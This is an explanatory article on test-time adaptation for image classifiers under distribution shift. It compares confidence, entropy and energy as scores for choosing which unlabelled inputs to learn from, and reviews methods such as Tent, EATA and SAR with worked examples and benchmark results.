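# Choosing Which Unlabelled Test Inputs to Adapt On: Confidence, Entropy, Energy and Monte Carlo Dropout

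## What is test-time adaptation, and why not learn from every input?

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model while it is in use, using the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. It aims to recover accuracy under distribution shift, when the data a model meets in use differ from its training data. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures from a roadside camera into 1,000 kinds of object, and its training photographs show those objects in clear air. When fog comes down, a person would still recognise most of the objects, but the haze flattens the contrast and changes the numbers inside the network, so many of its answers are wrong. The fog would lift before a company could collect and label enough foggy pictures. However, the camera keeps supplying unlabelled foggy pictures, which hold information about how the inputs have changed.

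Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three versions of the problem by the available data. A method may have the whole unlabelled test set and process it many times. It may adapt to a single batch (a small group of inputs that the network processes together) and then discard its updates. Or it may work online, seeing each batch in a stream once and keeping the effects of earlier updates. The camera needs the online version because its model has only its own parameters and the current batch, since the training photographs may be too large or too private to ship with it, and each prediction is due immediately. The idea has since spread well beyond cameras. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, treat test-time adaptation as a special case of test-time learning, a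 family of methods by which deployed systems of many kinds change their own state in response to what they encounter.

A classifier outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the model's confidence, and its class is the predicted class. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln C when all C classes are equally likely, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. A predicted class used as if it were the true label is called a pseudo-label. Self-training means updating a model on its own predictions, whether by training on pseudo-labels or by lowering the predictions' entropy.

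Most of the updating happens in the normalisation layers, which sit between the other layers and keep the numbers in a workable range. Each one subtracts a mean from every channel of its input (a channel is the output of one learned feature detector), divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In batch normalisation, the most common kind in image networks, the mean and standard deviation used at test time normally come from the training data, so they are out of date when the test images are foggy.

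The simplest remedy is batch-statistics adaptation, which re-estimates those means and variances on the incoming test inputs and leaves every learned weight unchanged. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* as a baseline for corrupted images, using the training statistics as a prior to stabilise the estimate from each test batch. It needs no gradient, so it takes hardly more computation than ordinary use.

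### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to the validation pictures of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each has five levels of severity, with 5 the worst. Fog, one of the 15, is generated separately for each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, so that the test measures how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C use the same method on small pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

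PACS and Waterbirds contain a different sort of shift. PACS has seven object classes in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and a model trained on some styles is tested on another. For Waterbirds, researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. Nearly all the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and nearly all the landbirds over land, but the test set mixes the backgrounds evenly. A model that has learned to rely on the background fails on the combinations that were rare in training, so researchers report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

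The order of the stream matters as much as its content. In the easier protocol, the model adapts to one corruption, and the experimenter restores the original weights before the next. In a continual stream, the distribution keeps changing and nobody resets the weights, which is closer to what a camera encounters over a year.

### Tent

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for most later work. The method minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on the test inputs by changing only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the parameters. For each batch of test inputs (64 images in the ImageNet experiments), every normalisation layer replaces its training mean and variance with the batch's, so Tent includes batch-statistics adaptation. After the network outputs its predictions, a backward pass computes how their average entropy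 depends on each scale and shift, and Tent moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. Because this update follows the predictions, it affects only later batches.

Wang and colleagues supported entropy as a training signal with empirical results on CIFAR-100-C, where predictions with lower entropy were more often correct and heavier corruption brought higher entropy. They updated only a few parameters to keep the method stable. When it updated all the weights, it never did better than the unadapted network.

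The table below shows their results at severity 5 beside fog results for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The CIFAR columns are averages over all 15 corruptions. Every network in the table uses batch normalisation.

| Error at severity 5 (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C, fog only |
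|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 | 75.6 |
| Batch statistics only | 17.3 | 42.6 | 51.5 |
| Pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold | 15.7 | 41.2 | not tested |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 | 42.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the batch statistics. On fog, they remove 24 points of error and entropy minimisation removes 9 more. On CIFAR-10-C, the reductions are 23.5 and 3 points. The value of self-training, or of choosing inputs for it, therefore has to be measured against the second row, not the first.

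Tent also failed in some of the original paper's experiments. On a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets with a natural shift, whose makers repeated the collection procedures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### What one update does

The gradient of the entropy shows why the method can go either way. Write z_k for the logit of class k, p_k for its softmax probability and H for the entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j. A small rise in z_k changes p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k), and every other p_j at the rate −p_j p_k. Substituting these into H and collecting terms gives

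∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H).

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and the appendix to Kang and Guo (2026), *CAMA*, both give the derivation step by step. A descent step moves against the gradient, so it changes each logit by an amount proportional to p_k (log p_k + H). The logit rises when p_k exceeds e^(−H) and falls when p_k is smaller, and the changes across all classes sum to zero.

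Kang and Guo prove that the upward push is always largest for the leading class. Entropy is the average of −log p over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, and the leading class has the smallest −log p, so its bracket cannot be negative. Any class with a lower probability either has a negative bracket or has two positive factors, both smaller than the leading class's. So the lead widens with every step, except when the probabilities are uniform and the gradient is zero.

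Suppose a model has only three classes and gives a foggy picture of a bridge logits of 2 for "geyser", 1 for "bridge" and 0 for "ship". The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy is 0.832. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits to reduce entropy changes them by +0.283, −0.141 and −0.142. The model then gives "geyser" a probability of 0.752 and "bridge" 0.181. The entropy has fallen, as the objective requires, but the true class has become less likely. The calculation would be the same if the picture had shown a geyser, because the formula doesn't use the true label. Pseudo-labelling works in a similar but blunter way, since training on "geyser" as the label raises that logit and lowers all the others.

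Tent updates scale and shift parameters that all inputs share, rather than the logits directly, so adapting on one image changes the predictions on the others. This is why the method works when most predictions are right, because the confident, correct majority sharpens features that also help with the uncertain inputs. When the errors lean the same way, they reinforce one another.

### Error accumulation and collapse

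Error accumulation harms a model gradually. A wrong prediction becomes a training signal, the update makes similar wrong predictions more likely, and these become the next training signal. This happens with text as well as images. *CTTA-T* (2025) tested text classifiers and traced the breakdown of existing methods on long sequences of tasks to noisy pseudo-labels.

The end state is collapse, in which the model assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that a model which always outputs the same class with full confidence has minimised the entropy objective perfectly. Wang and colleagues had noticed the problem for a single input, where entropy can be minimised trivially by putting all probability on the class that is already most probable. They relied on batches and shared parameters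 to prevent this, which makes a trivial solution harder to reach but does not rule it out.

Entropy minimisation can make a model assign almost every input to one class. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C fog at severity 5 and counted its predictions on held-out images. Geysers made up 0.2% of the true labels, but the network assigned 25.5% of the images to "geyser" even before adaptation, plausibly because fog looks like steam. After entropy minimisation, it assigned 99.3% to that class.

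This is the same corruption, at the same severity, on which Tent cut the error to 42.5% in the table above, but the networks differ in their normalisation. Nielen and colleagues used group normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within each picture and so has no batch statistics to update. The results probably differ because fresh batch statistics remove much of the lean towards "geyser" before entropy minimisation can amplify it, though no experiment in either paper isolates this effect.

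Whether entropy minimisation helps seems to depend a good deal on how biased the model's predictions are at the start. On tissue slides from different hospitals, about half of which showed tumours, a network trained at one hospital labelled 62.8% of another's slides normal. Entropy minimisation lowered this to 52.4%, close to the true share. At a further hospital, the share started at 85.0% and rose to 100%, so the model missed every tumour. These few cases cannot establish how much initial bias is too much, but a bound from Kang and Guo is consistent with the pattern. If every input in a batch has the same most likely class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the mean entropy. Reducing L to 0.1 therefore gives that class at least 90% of the batch's probability, regardless of what the images show.

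Long streams give errors more time to compound. Niu and colleagues ran Tent through the ImageNet-C corruptions without resetting it, and after the first three its accuracy fell towards 0% on both corrupted and clean pictures. The loss on clean pictures is called catastrophic forgetting. Tent also failed when the corruptions were mixed in one stream. At severity 5 it got 2.3% right, while the unadapted network got 18.0%. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Qin Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed CoTTA to reduce such failures. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over past weights and over altered copies of each picture, and it randomly resets a small part of the weights to their original values. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), most methods did worse on continual streams than on single shifts, but CoTTA did better on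 the two CIFAR sets.

### Two opposite choices

CoTTA is designed to make the training signal more accurate. Another defence is to withhold some inputs from the update, which requires a selection score, a number used to rank or filter inputs before the model learns from them. For self-training, it makes sense to select inputs with confident predictions, because those predictions are more often right and learning from a wrong pseudo-label does harm.

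In query selection, a person labels a few inputs or gives yes/no judgements on them, and the aim is to choose the inputs where this limited effort helps most. A label from a person pushes the logit of the true class up by 1 minus that class's current probability. For a picture that the model already classifies correctly at 99%, the push is 0.01, so labelling it wastes the person's time. For the foggy bridge, the push is 0.755. The usual rule is therefore to send the person the inputs with the least confident predictions, which is nearly the opposite of the rule for test-time adaptation.

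Choosing inputs for self-training is often confused in the literature with choosing inputs for people to label, partly because of the vocabulary. Niu and colleagues call their filter, which keeps low-entropy inputs for the update, "active sample selection", although "active learning" is the established name for asking people for labels and their method uses no human labels. The same score can serve both purposes, with the most confident inputs going to self-training and the least confident going to people, so both choices are vulnerable to confident mistakes. Suppose the model had called the bridge a geyser at 97%. A confidence filter would admit the picture to self-training with the wrong label, and a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person would skip it, though a correct label would have produced a push of at least 0.97.

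## How do confidence, entropy and energy rank the same inputs?

Choosing inputs, whether for self-training or for a person to label, starts with ranking them from certain to uncertain. Most methods rank by confidence, entropy or energy. All three scores need only the logits of one forward pass and no labels, so they take almost no extra computation, but they can rank the same inputs in three different orders.

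### The formulas

As before, z_k is a logit, p_k a softmax probability and C the number of classes.

| Score | Formula | Range | Most certain when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | max p_k | 1/C to 1 | high |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k ln p_k | 0 to ln C | low |
| Energy | −T ln Σ exp(z_k / T) | any real number | low |

The temperature T is a positive number, usually 1, in which case energy is minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed energy as a score for spotting inputs unlike the training data in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well. That makes sense because, for a very large T, the formula approaches a constant minus the average logit, which does not show how far the top logits stand out.

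Consider three inputs to a classifier with three classes.

| Input | Logits | Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7.6, 0 | 0.599, 0.401, 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −8.51 |
| B | 2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.647, 0.176, 0.176 | 0.65 | 0.89 | −2.44 |
| C | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.37 | −3.09 |

For input A, the exponentials of the logits are 2,981, 1,998 and 1, which add up to 4,980. The confidence is 2,981 divided by 4,980, and the energy is minus the log of 4,980. The three classes contribute 0.307, 0.366 and 0.002 to the entropy.

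From most to least certain, confidence ranks the inputs C, B, A, entropy ranks them C, A, B, and energy ranks them A, C, B. Input A might be a picture that strongly resembles both a bridge and a pier, while input B weakly resembles one class. A method that self-trains on the most certain input would choose C under confidence or entropy but A under energy. The pseudo-label for A has only a 60% chance of being right, even if the probabilities are accurate. A method that sends the least certain input to a person would send A under confidence and B under entropy or energy.

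### Why confidence and entropy can disagree

With two classes, confidence and entropy always rank inputs in the same order, because one probability determines the other. With three or more, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. At a confidence p of at least one half, entropy is lowest when one other class has all of the remaining 1 − p and highest when all the other classes share it equally. With C classes, the difference is (1 − p) ln(C − 1). Input B has higher confidence than input A but also higher entropy, because A's entropy is close to the lowest possible at its confidence and B's is the highest possible at its confidence.

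This gap widens with the number of classes. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an input with a confidence of 0.6 can have any entropy from 0.67 to 3.44. At a confidence of 0.99 the range is only 0.06 to 0.13, so the choice between the two scores matters little for a filter that admits only inputs with at least that confidence.

Temperature can also change the ranking. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 2, a common kind of correction for an overconfident model, lowers the confidence of input A to 0.54 and of input B to 0.49, so A now ranks above B.

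### What energy adds

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. Confidence and entropy therefore stay the same, while energy falls by the constant at any temperature. If all of input B's logits rose by 10, its energy would drop to −12.44, the lowest of the three inputs.

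*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) uses this spare degree of freedom to define a density over inputs. It treats exp(z_y)/Z as the joint probability density of an input and its label y, where Z is a normalising constant. Summing over the labels gives the input a density of exp(−E)/Z, where E is its energy at T = 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every input, so ranking by energy is equivalent to ranking by this density, and low energy means that the input is typical of what the model has learned.

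An ordinary classifier's training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so two networks could produce identical softmax probabilities and still rank inputs differently by energy. Grathwohl and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that fits the input density directly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary classifiers and argued that normal training already lowers the energy of the training data.

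The gradient gives some support to that argument. If a training step acts directly on the logits, the energy of the example falls at a rate proportional to p_y − Σ p_k², where y is the true class. This is positive when the true class has the largest probability, unless the model is certain or all classes tie exactly. In *Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2021) prove that, for a one-layer linear classifier, a training step on a correctly classified example lowers its energy. When the model gives the true class very little probability, the energy rises instead. Training therefore tends to give familiar inputs low energy, but does not guarantee it for any single input.

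Energy is also closely tied to the largest logit. Liu and colleagues show that, at T = 1, the log of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. So −E lies between the largest logit and that logit plus ln C. For input A, the range is 8 to 9.10, and −E is 8.51. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists the maximum logit as a separate detection score, and it will often rank inputs similarly to energy.

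Energy can be low even when the model has no preference among the classes, which makes it awkward to use for self-training. An input with logits (3, 3, 3), for example, has an energy of −4.10, lower than input C's. Raising any logit lowers the energy, including the logit of a wrong class. A low energy therefore suggests that an input resembles the training data, but the predicted label may still be wrong.

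Experiments by Liu and colleagues support energy as a measure of familiarity, within limits. They gave a CIFAR-10 network a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes, and its confidence was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 picture. The energies were much easier to tell apart, at −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture. Across six sets of foreign images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, 51.0% of the foreign images also passed under confidence and 33.0% under energy. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 80.4% and 73.6%.

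Energy's advantage over confidence is smaller across the whole ranking. On CIFAR-10, a random familiar picture ranked above a random foreign one 90.9% of the time under confidence and 91.9% under energy, though confidence did better on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the figure was 75.5% under confidence and 79.6% under energy.

Energy can also carry some information about errors on ordinary test images. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. −E was 32.49 for the image the network classified correctly and 14.08 for the other, whose true class it ranked 27th. This is only one chosen pair, but across the CIFAR-100 test set −E also tended to be lower when the network ranked the true class lower.

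### The sign trap

Familiar inputs have low energy (E), but many papers use −E as the score. Liu and colleagues do this to follow the convention that familiar inputs score higher, and they accept an input as familiar when −E exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detection methods on pictures of plant diseases, uses E itself, so a higher score means a less familiar input.

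*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of picking uncertain inputs for a person to judge, and lists "minimum energy" beside maximum entropy and minimum confidence. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of energy, that rule picks the most familiar inputs, which would be input A in the example above. The rule makes sense only if it means the smallest −E, which would pick input B. The paper's appendix gives no formula, so the weak result for this baseline should count for little until someone checks the sign in the code.

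Xie and colleagues correctly word their rule the other way, asking for labels on inputs with the *highest* energy. Within that group, they prefer inputs with a small gap between the two largest logits, so they score familiarity and ambiguity separately. If the high-energy group were inputs B and C, they would choose B, whose gap is 1.3, over C, whose gap is 3. Ranking by the gap alone would put A first, with a gap of 0.4.

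Sign errors are common in descriptions of energy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the formula of Liu and colleagues but then states that unfamiliar inputs usually get *lower* energy, when they usually get higher energy. Akhavan Attar and colleagues plot −E but write in the caption that the harder images shift towards lower energy, although by their definition the energy rises.

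In the original energy paper, Liu and colleagues also fine-tune networks with a penalty on familiar inputs whose energy is above one margin and on unfamiliar inputs whose energy is below another. This opens a gap between the groups only if the margin for familiar inputs is the lower one. The paper lists candidates of −3 to −7 for familiar inputs and −15 to −27 for unfamiliar ones, so the lists are probably swapped. The safest check is to score a few training pictures and a few obviously unfamiliar ones and see which group has lower energy.

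### Where to put the cut-off

Selecting inputs from a ranking requires a cut-off. An absolute threshold compares each score with a fixed number. For example, SoTTA, which Lee and colleagues use as a baseline, requires a confidence of 0.99. Such a threshold works on a single input and can reject a whole batch if every prediction is doubtful. However, a number tuned on one model and dataset may not suit another. *Energy-based Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises the thresholds of EATA and SAR, two adaptation methods with entropy filters, as static, dataset-dependent and sensitive.

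Part of the problem with entropy is that its maximum depends on the number of classes. An entropy of 1 is close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes but fairly low for 1,000. The usual remedy is to scale the threshold by the maximum, which is the natural log of the number of classes. SAR admits inputs with an entropy below 0.4 times the maximum, so its threshold is 0.44 for three classes, 0.92 for ten and 2.76 for 1,000. Of the three inputs in the example, only C would pass.

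Scaling the threshold with ln C does not keep the filter equally strict, though. A prediction that divides its probability equally among m classes has entropy ln m, so it passes a threshold of 0.4 ln C whenever m is below C to the power 0.4. With 10 classes, the filter accepts a tie between two at most, but with 1,000 it accepts a tie among 15, where the confidence is under 0.07. Exact ties are rare, but the threshold is clearly much looser on ImageNet than one would expect from the factor of 0.4.

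Energy has no natural scale to divide by, because its level depends on the network. Liu and colleagues set their threshold at the value that accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* derives its fine-tuning margins from its own model's energies instead of using the published ones. Both methods need some familiar data, which a camera adapting its model may not have on board.

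A relative cut-off keeps a fixed share of each batch, such as the 10% with the lowest entropy, or a fixed number, as when Lee and colleagues send the k least certain inputs per batch to a person. It uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged. However, the selection has the same size however good or bad the predictions are. In a batch of 64, a 10% rule admits about six inputs even if the model has misclassified nearly the whole batch, and drops the other 58 even if every prediction is right. Whether an input is selected also depends on the other inputs in the batch.

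### Entropy against softmax probability in CLIP

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares entropy with confidence, which it calls maximum softmax probability. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The researchers used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet models often misclassify, and made 64 views of each photograph, consisting of the original and 63 randomly altered copies. CLIP classified every view, and they kept the most certain fraction, ranked by either entropy or confidence. One of two methods, TPT or TPS, then adapted the model to the photograph by lowering the entropy of its predictions on those views. TPT changes the text prompt, and TPS shifts the stored text representation of each class. The researchers reset the model before each new photograph.

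| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | All views | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT, entropy | 49.07 | 49.65 | 50.24 | 51.55 | 52.03 |
| TPT, confidence | 49.07 | 49.55 | 50.16 | 51.00 | 51.72 |
| TPS, entropy | 50.75 | 52.12 | 54.51 | 57.17 | 58.47 |
| TPS, confidence | 50.75 | 51.72 | 53.23 | 55.61 | 56.89 |

Entropy did better than confidence whenever the filter removed any views, and accuracy rose each time the filter became stricter. The filter's strictness mattered more than the choice of score. For TPS, keeping only the top 10% of views by entropy, instead of all of them, gained 7.7 points, while using entropy instead of confidence at 10% gained 1.6. For TPT, the difference between the scores never exceeded 0.55 points, and at 50% it was 0.08, or about six of 7,500 photographs. Huang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the TPT differences could easily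 be noise, but the TPS differences at 50% and below look real. Their main text describes the two scores as performing similarly. Over whole batches, the correlation with accuracy was −0.93 for entropy and 0.92 for confidence.

This experiment chose among 64 views of one picture, whereas a filter for a stream has to choose among different test inputs. All 64 views share the same true label, so discarding 58 of them loses little, and the discarded views are often crops that miss the object. In a stream, each discarded input may be the only example of its class or of a new kind of fog. Niu and colleagues warn in their survey that confidence filters can discard useful hard inputs when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. The best share of test inputs to keep could therefore be far above 10%, and the CLIP experiment did not measure it.

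## How do entropy filters work, and what do they gain?

Most entropy filters for streams of test inputs build on EATA, which Niu and colleagues published in 2022. EATA keeps Tent's objective and updates the same scales and shifts, but it skips inputs whose predictions are uncertain or resemble those it has already learned from.

### EATA step by step

The network first classifies a batch of 64 images. EATA then compares the entropy H of each prediction with a cut-off H₀ of 0.4 ln C, the value that SAR later adopted (2.76 for 1,000 classes). An input at or above the cut-off gets a weight of 0, and an input below it gets

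weight = exp(H₀ − H).

A fully certain prediction therefore counts about 16 times as much as one just under the cut-off. With ten classes, the ratio is only 2.5.

The table below applies this formula to six predictions over 1,000 classes. The push is how much a gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the largest logit, calculated with the entropy gradient formula given earlier. Tent applies the push unchanged, and EATA multiplies it by the weight.

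| Prediction | Entropy | Push under Tent | EATA's weight | Push under EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on one class, 1% on another | 0.06 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 0.68 |
| 90% on one class, 10% on another | 0.33 | 0.20 | 11.5 | 2.26 |
| 60% on one class, 40% on another | 0.67 | 0.10 | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| 50% on each of two classes | 0.69 | 0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 70% on one class, the rest spread over 999 | 2.68 | 1.63 | 1.1 | 1.76 |
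| 60% on one class, the rest spread over 999 | 3.44 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |

The filter admits a tie between two classes but rejects a 60% prediction whose remainder is spread evenly, although only the second has a clear favourite. With the remainder spread evenly, a prediction needs about 69% confidence to pass. The gradients partly justify this. Under Tent, the spread-out 60% prediction would push its leading logit nearly nine times as hard as the 90% prediction, although its label is much less certain. Admitting ties does little harm in a single step, because an exact tie produces no push and a near-tie only a small one.

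EATA's second filter removes inputs whose predictions are too similar to earlier ones. It keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities, weighting the old average 90% and the new batch 10%. It drops an input if the cosine similarity between its prediction and this average is 0.05 or more (0.4 for CIFAR-10). Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of probabilities are proportional and 0 when they have no class in common. Niu and colleagues wanted to save computation, since similar predictions produce similar gradients.

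This filter probably does more than that. If the running average is uniform over 1,000 classes, a threshold of 0.05 rejects every prediction whose squared probabilities add up to less than 0.4, including a three-way tie, which the entropy filter admits. If the average leans strongly towards some classes, the filter counteracts the lean. On a foggy stream where "geyser" has a quarter of the average probability, a confident "geyser" prediction has a similarity close to 1, so the model does not update on it, while confident predictions of rarer classes still pass.

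EATA also penalises moving the scales and shifts away from their original values, more heavily for parameters that matter more on familiar images. To estimate this importance, Niu and colleagues ran the original network on 2,000 unlabelled familiar images, used its predicted classes as labels, and averaged the squared gradient for each parameter. They suggest collecting such images with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, citing the energy score among others. In the long stream where Tent's accuracy fell towards 0%, EATA's accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to the original network's.

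### Gains on ImageNet-C

Niu and colleagues tested the two filters on 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation.

| Images used for the update | Error, level 3 (%) | Backward passes, level 3 | Error, level 5 (%) | Backward passes, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in Tent | 45.3 | 50,000 | 71.6 | 50,000 |
| Entropy filter with weights | 43.0 | 37,943 | 65.7 | 26,694 |
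| Both filters | 42.6 | 29,051 | 65.0 | 19,121 |

At level 5, the network's error was 97.8% without adaptation. Batch statistics alone reduced it by 13.3 points to 84.5%, Tent's updates reduced it by another 12.9 points, and the filters by a further 6.6, nearly all of which came from the entropy filter. At level 3, the filters reduced error by 2.7 points. Milder noise leaves fewer uncertain predictions to remove, and the entropy filter dropped 24% of the images at level 3, compared with 47% at level 5.

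The experiment cannot show how much of this gain comes from leaving images out, because the entropy filter also adds the weights, which multiply each admitted image's gradient by a factor between 1 and 16. EATA therefore takes larger steps than Tent at the same learning rate, and larger steps alone could have lowered the error.

Averaged over all 15 corruptions at level 5, the filters without the penalty lowered Tent's error from 57.4% to 51.9%. The gain was 19.9 points for reduced contrast, 2.6 for fog and 0.5 for brightness, where Tent already did well. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain was 0.8 points averaged over all five levels. The whole method, EATA, helped most where Tent collapsed. On the mixed stream, Tent got 2.3% right and EATA got 26.6%, 8.6 points more than the unadapted network.

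EATA cuts backward passes by a larger proportion than it cuts running time, because it runs the selected images through the network a second time to compute their gradients. On the Gaussian noise images, Tent took 113 seconds and EATA took 102.

Niu and colleagues also varied the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.55 times ln 1000, again on Gaussian noise at level 5. Error was lowest between 0.4 and 0.5 and rose on both sides. They explain that a low cut-off leaves too few images to learn from and a high one includes images that give unreliable gradients. They chose 0.4 because it needs fewer backward passes than 0.5.

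This explanation is plausible, but raising the cut-off H₀ both admits more images and enlarges the step for every image already admitted, because H₀ also appears in the weight. The weight of a fully certain image rises from 4 at a factor of 0.20 to 45 at 0.55. A sweep that held the average weight fixed would separate the two effects.

### SAR: entropy as a stand-in for gradient size

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied streams that break the usual assumptions, with mixed corruptions, batches of a single image, or images sorted by class. Batch normalisation works poorly in all three cases because the statistics of a batch no longer describe the whole stream. On class-sorted streams at corruption level 5, a batch-normalised ResNet-50 classified 18.0% of images correctly without adaptation, 2.1% with Tent and 0.9% with EATA. The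 entropy filter cannot help much there, because the bad statistics have already distorted the predictions it uses.

The researchers therefore turned to two networks that normalise each image separately, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer (ViT-Base) with layer normalisation. Tent still collapsed on some corruptions. On Gaussian noise at level 5, the size of the gradient rose sharply as the group-normalised network began to collapse, then fell to almost zero once the network gave nearly every image the same class. At level 3, the gradient stayed in a stable range and the network kept working.

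Rejecting inputs with large gradients directly is difficult because the typical size of a gradient differs between networks and corruptions, so no single threshold suits them all. Entropy has a known maximum, and computing it needs no backward pass. The researchers plotted gradient size against entropy and found that a cut-off on entropy removes some of the inputs with large gradients. The plot has four regions.

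| | Small gradient | Large gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy below the cut-off | Admitted, and safe to learn from | Admitted, but may do harm |
| Entropy above the cut-off | Rejected, with an unreliable label | Rejected, and likely to do harm |

The spread-out 70% prediction in the earlier table is an example of the top-right region. Its entropy is just under the cut-off, but the entropy gradient with respect to its leading logit has a magnitude of 1.63, about eight times that of the 90% prediction. The match is only loose, because the researchers measured the gradient over all the trainable parameters, which also depends on the rest of the network.

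SAR uses EATA's cut-off but not its weights, and it changes the update to limit the effect of harmful inputs that pass the cut-off. It computes the gradient of the entropy on the admitted images, moves the parameters a short distance (0.05) in the direction that raises the entropy most, and computes a second gradient there. It then undoes that move and takes its descent step with the second gradient. This procedure, called sharpness-aware minimisation, favours flat regions of the loss, where a bad update changes the predictions less. SAR also restores the parameters from before adaptation when the running average of the entropy becomes very small, because a collapsed model produces predictions with almost no entropy.

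The next table gives accuracy at level 5 on class-sorted streams, as each part is added to plain entropy minimisation. The averages cover all 15 corruptions.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | ResNet-50, fog | ViT, average | ViT, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 17.9 | 33.6 | 29.9 | 15.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 47.6 | 10.1 |
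| + entropy filter | 31.7 | 34.5 | 2.4 | 53.1 | 13.3 |
| + sharpness-aware update | 37.0 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 54.5 | 19.7 |
| + recovery | 37.0 | 33.6 | 49.0 | 58.2 | 49.1 |

The filter prevented the collapse on Gaussian noise but made no difference on fog, where a group-normalised ResNet-50 tends to predict "geyser". It probably failed on fog because many of the wrong predictions are confident and so pass the filter. It lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 24.4% to 14.5% on zoom blur and from 8.5% to 3.1% on glass blur. On average, the ResNet with the filter alone was only about one point better than without adaptation.

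On this network, the sharpness-aware update restored performance on fog, so it was as important as the filter. For the transformer, most of the gain from the last step came from resetting the weights on snow and frost.

Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient instead of rejecting inputs, did much worse on the transformer with shot noise. Tight limits barely improved on the unadapted model, and looser ones did not prevent it from collapsing.

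### Adding penalties on the features

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends SAR without changing its cut-off and repeats the ablation on the transformer in all three difficult settings. On the stream of mixed corruptions, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 16.5% to 55.2%, and the sharpness-aware update added only 1.9 points. With single-image batches, the filter added 2.8 points and the sharpness-aware update added 5.2. The filter's value thus depends partly on how close plain entropy minimisation comes to collapse.

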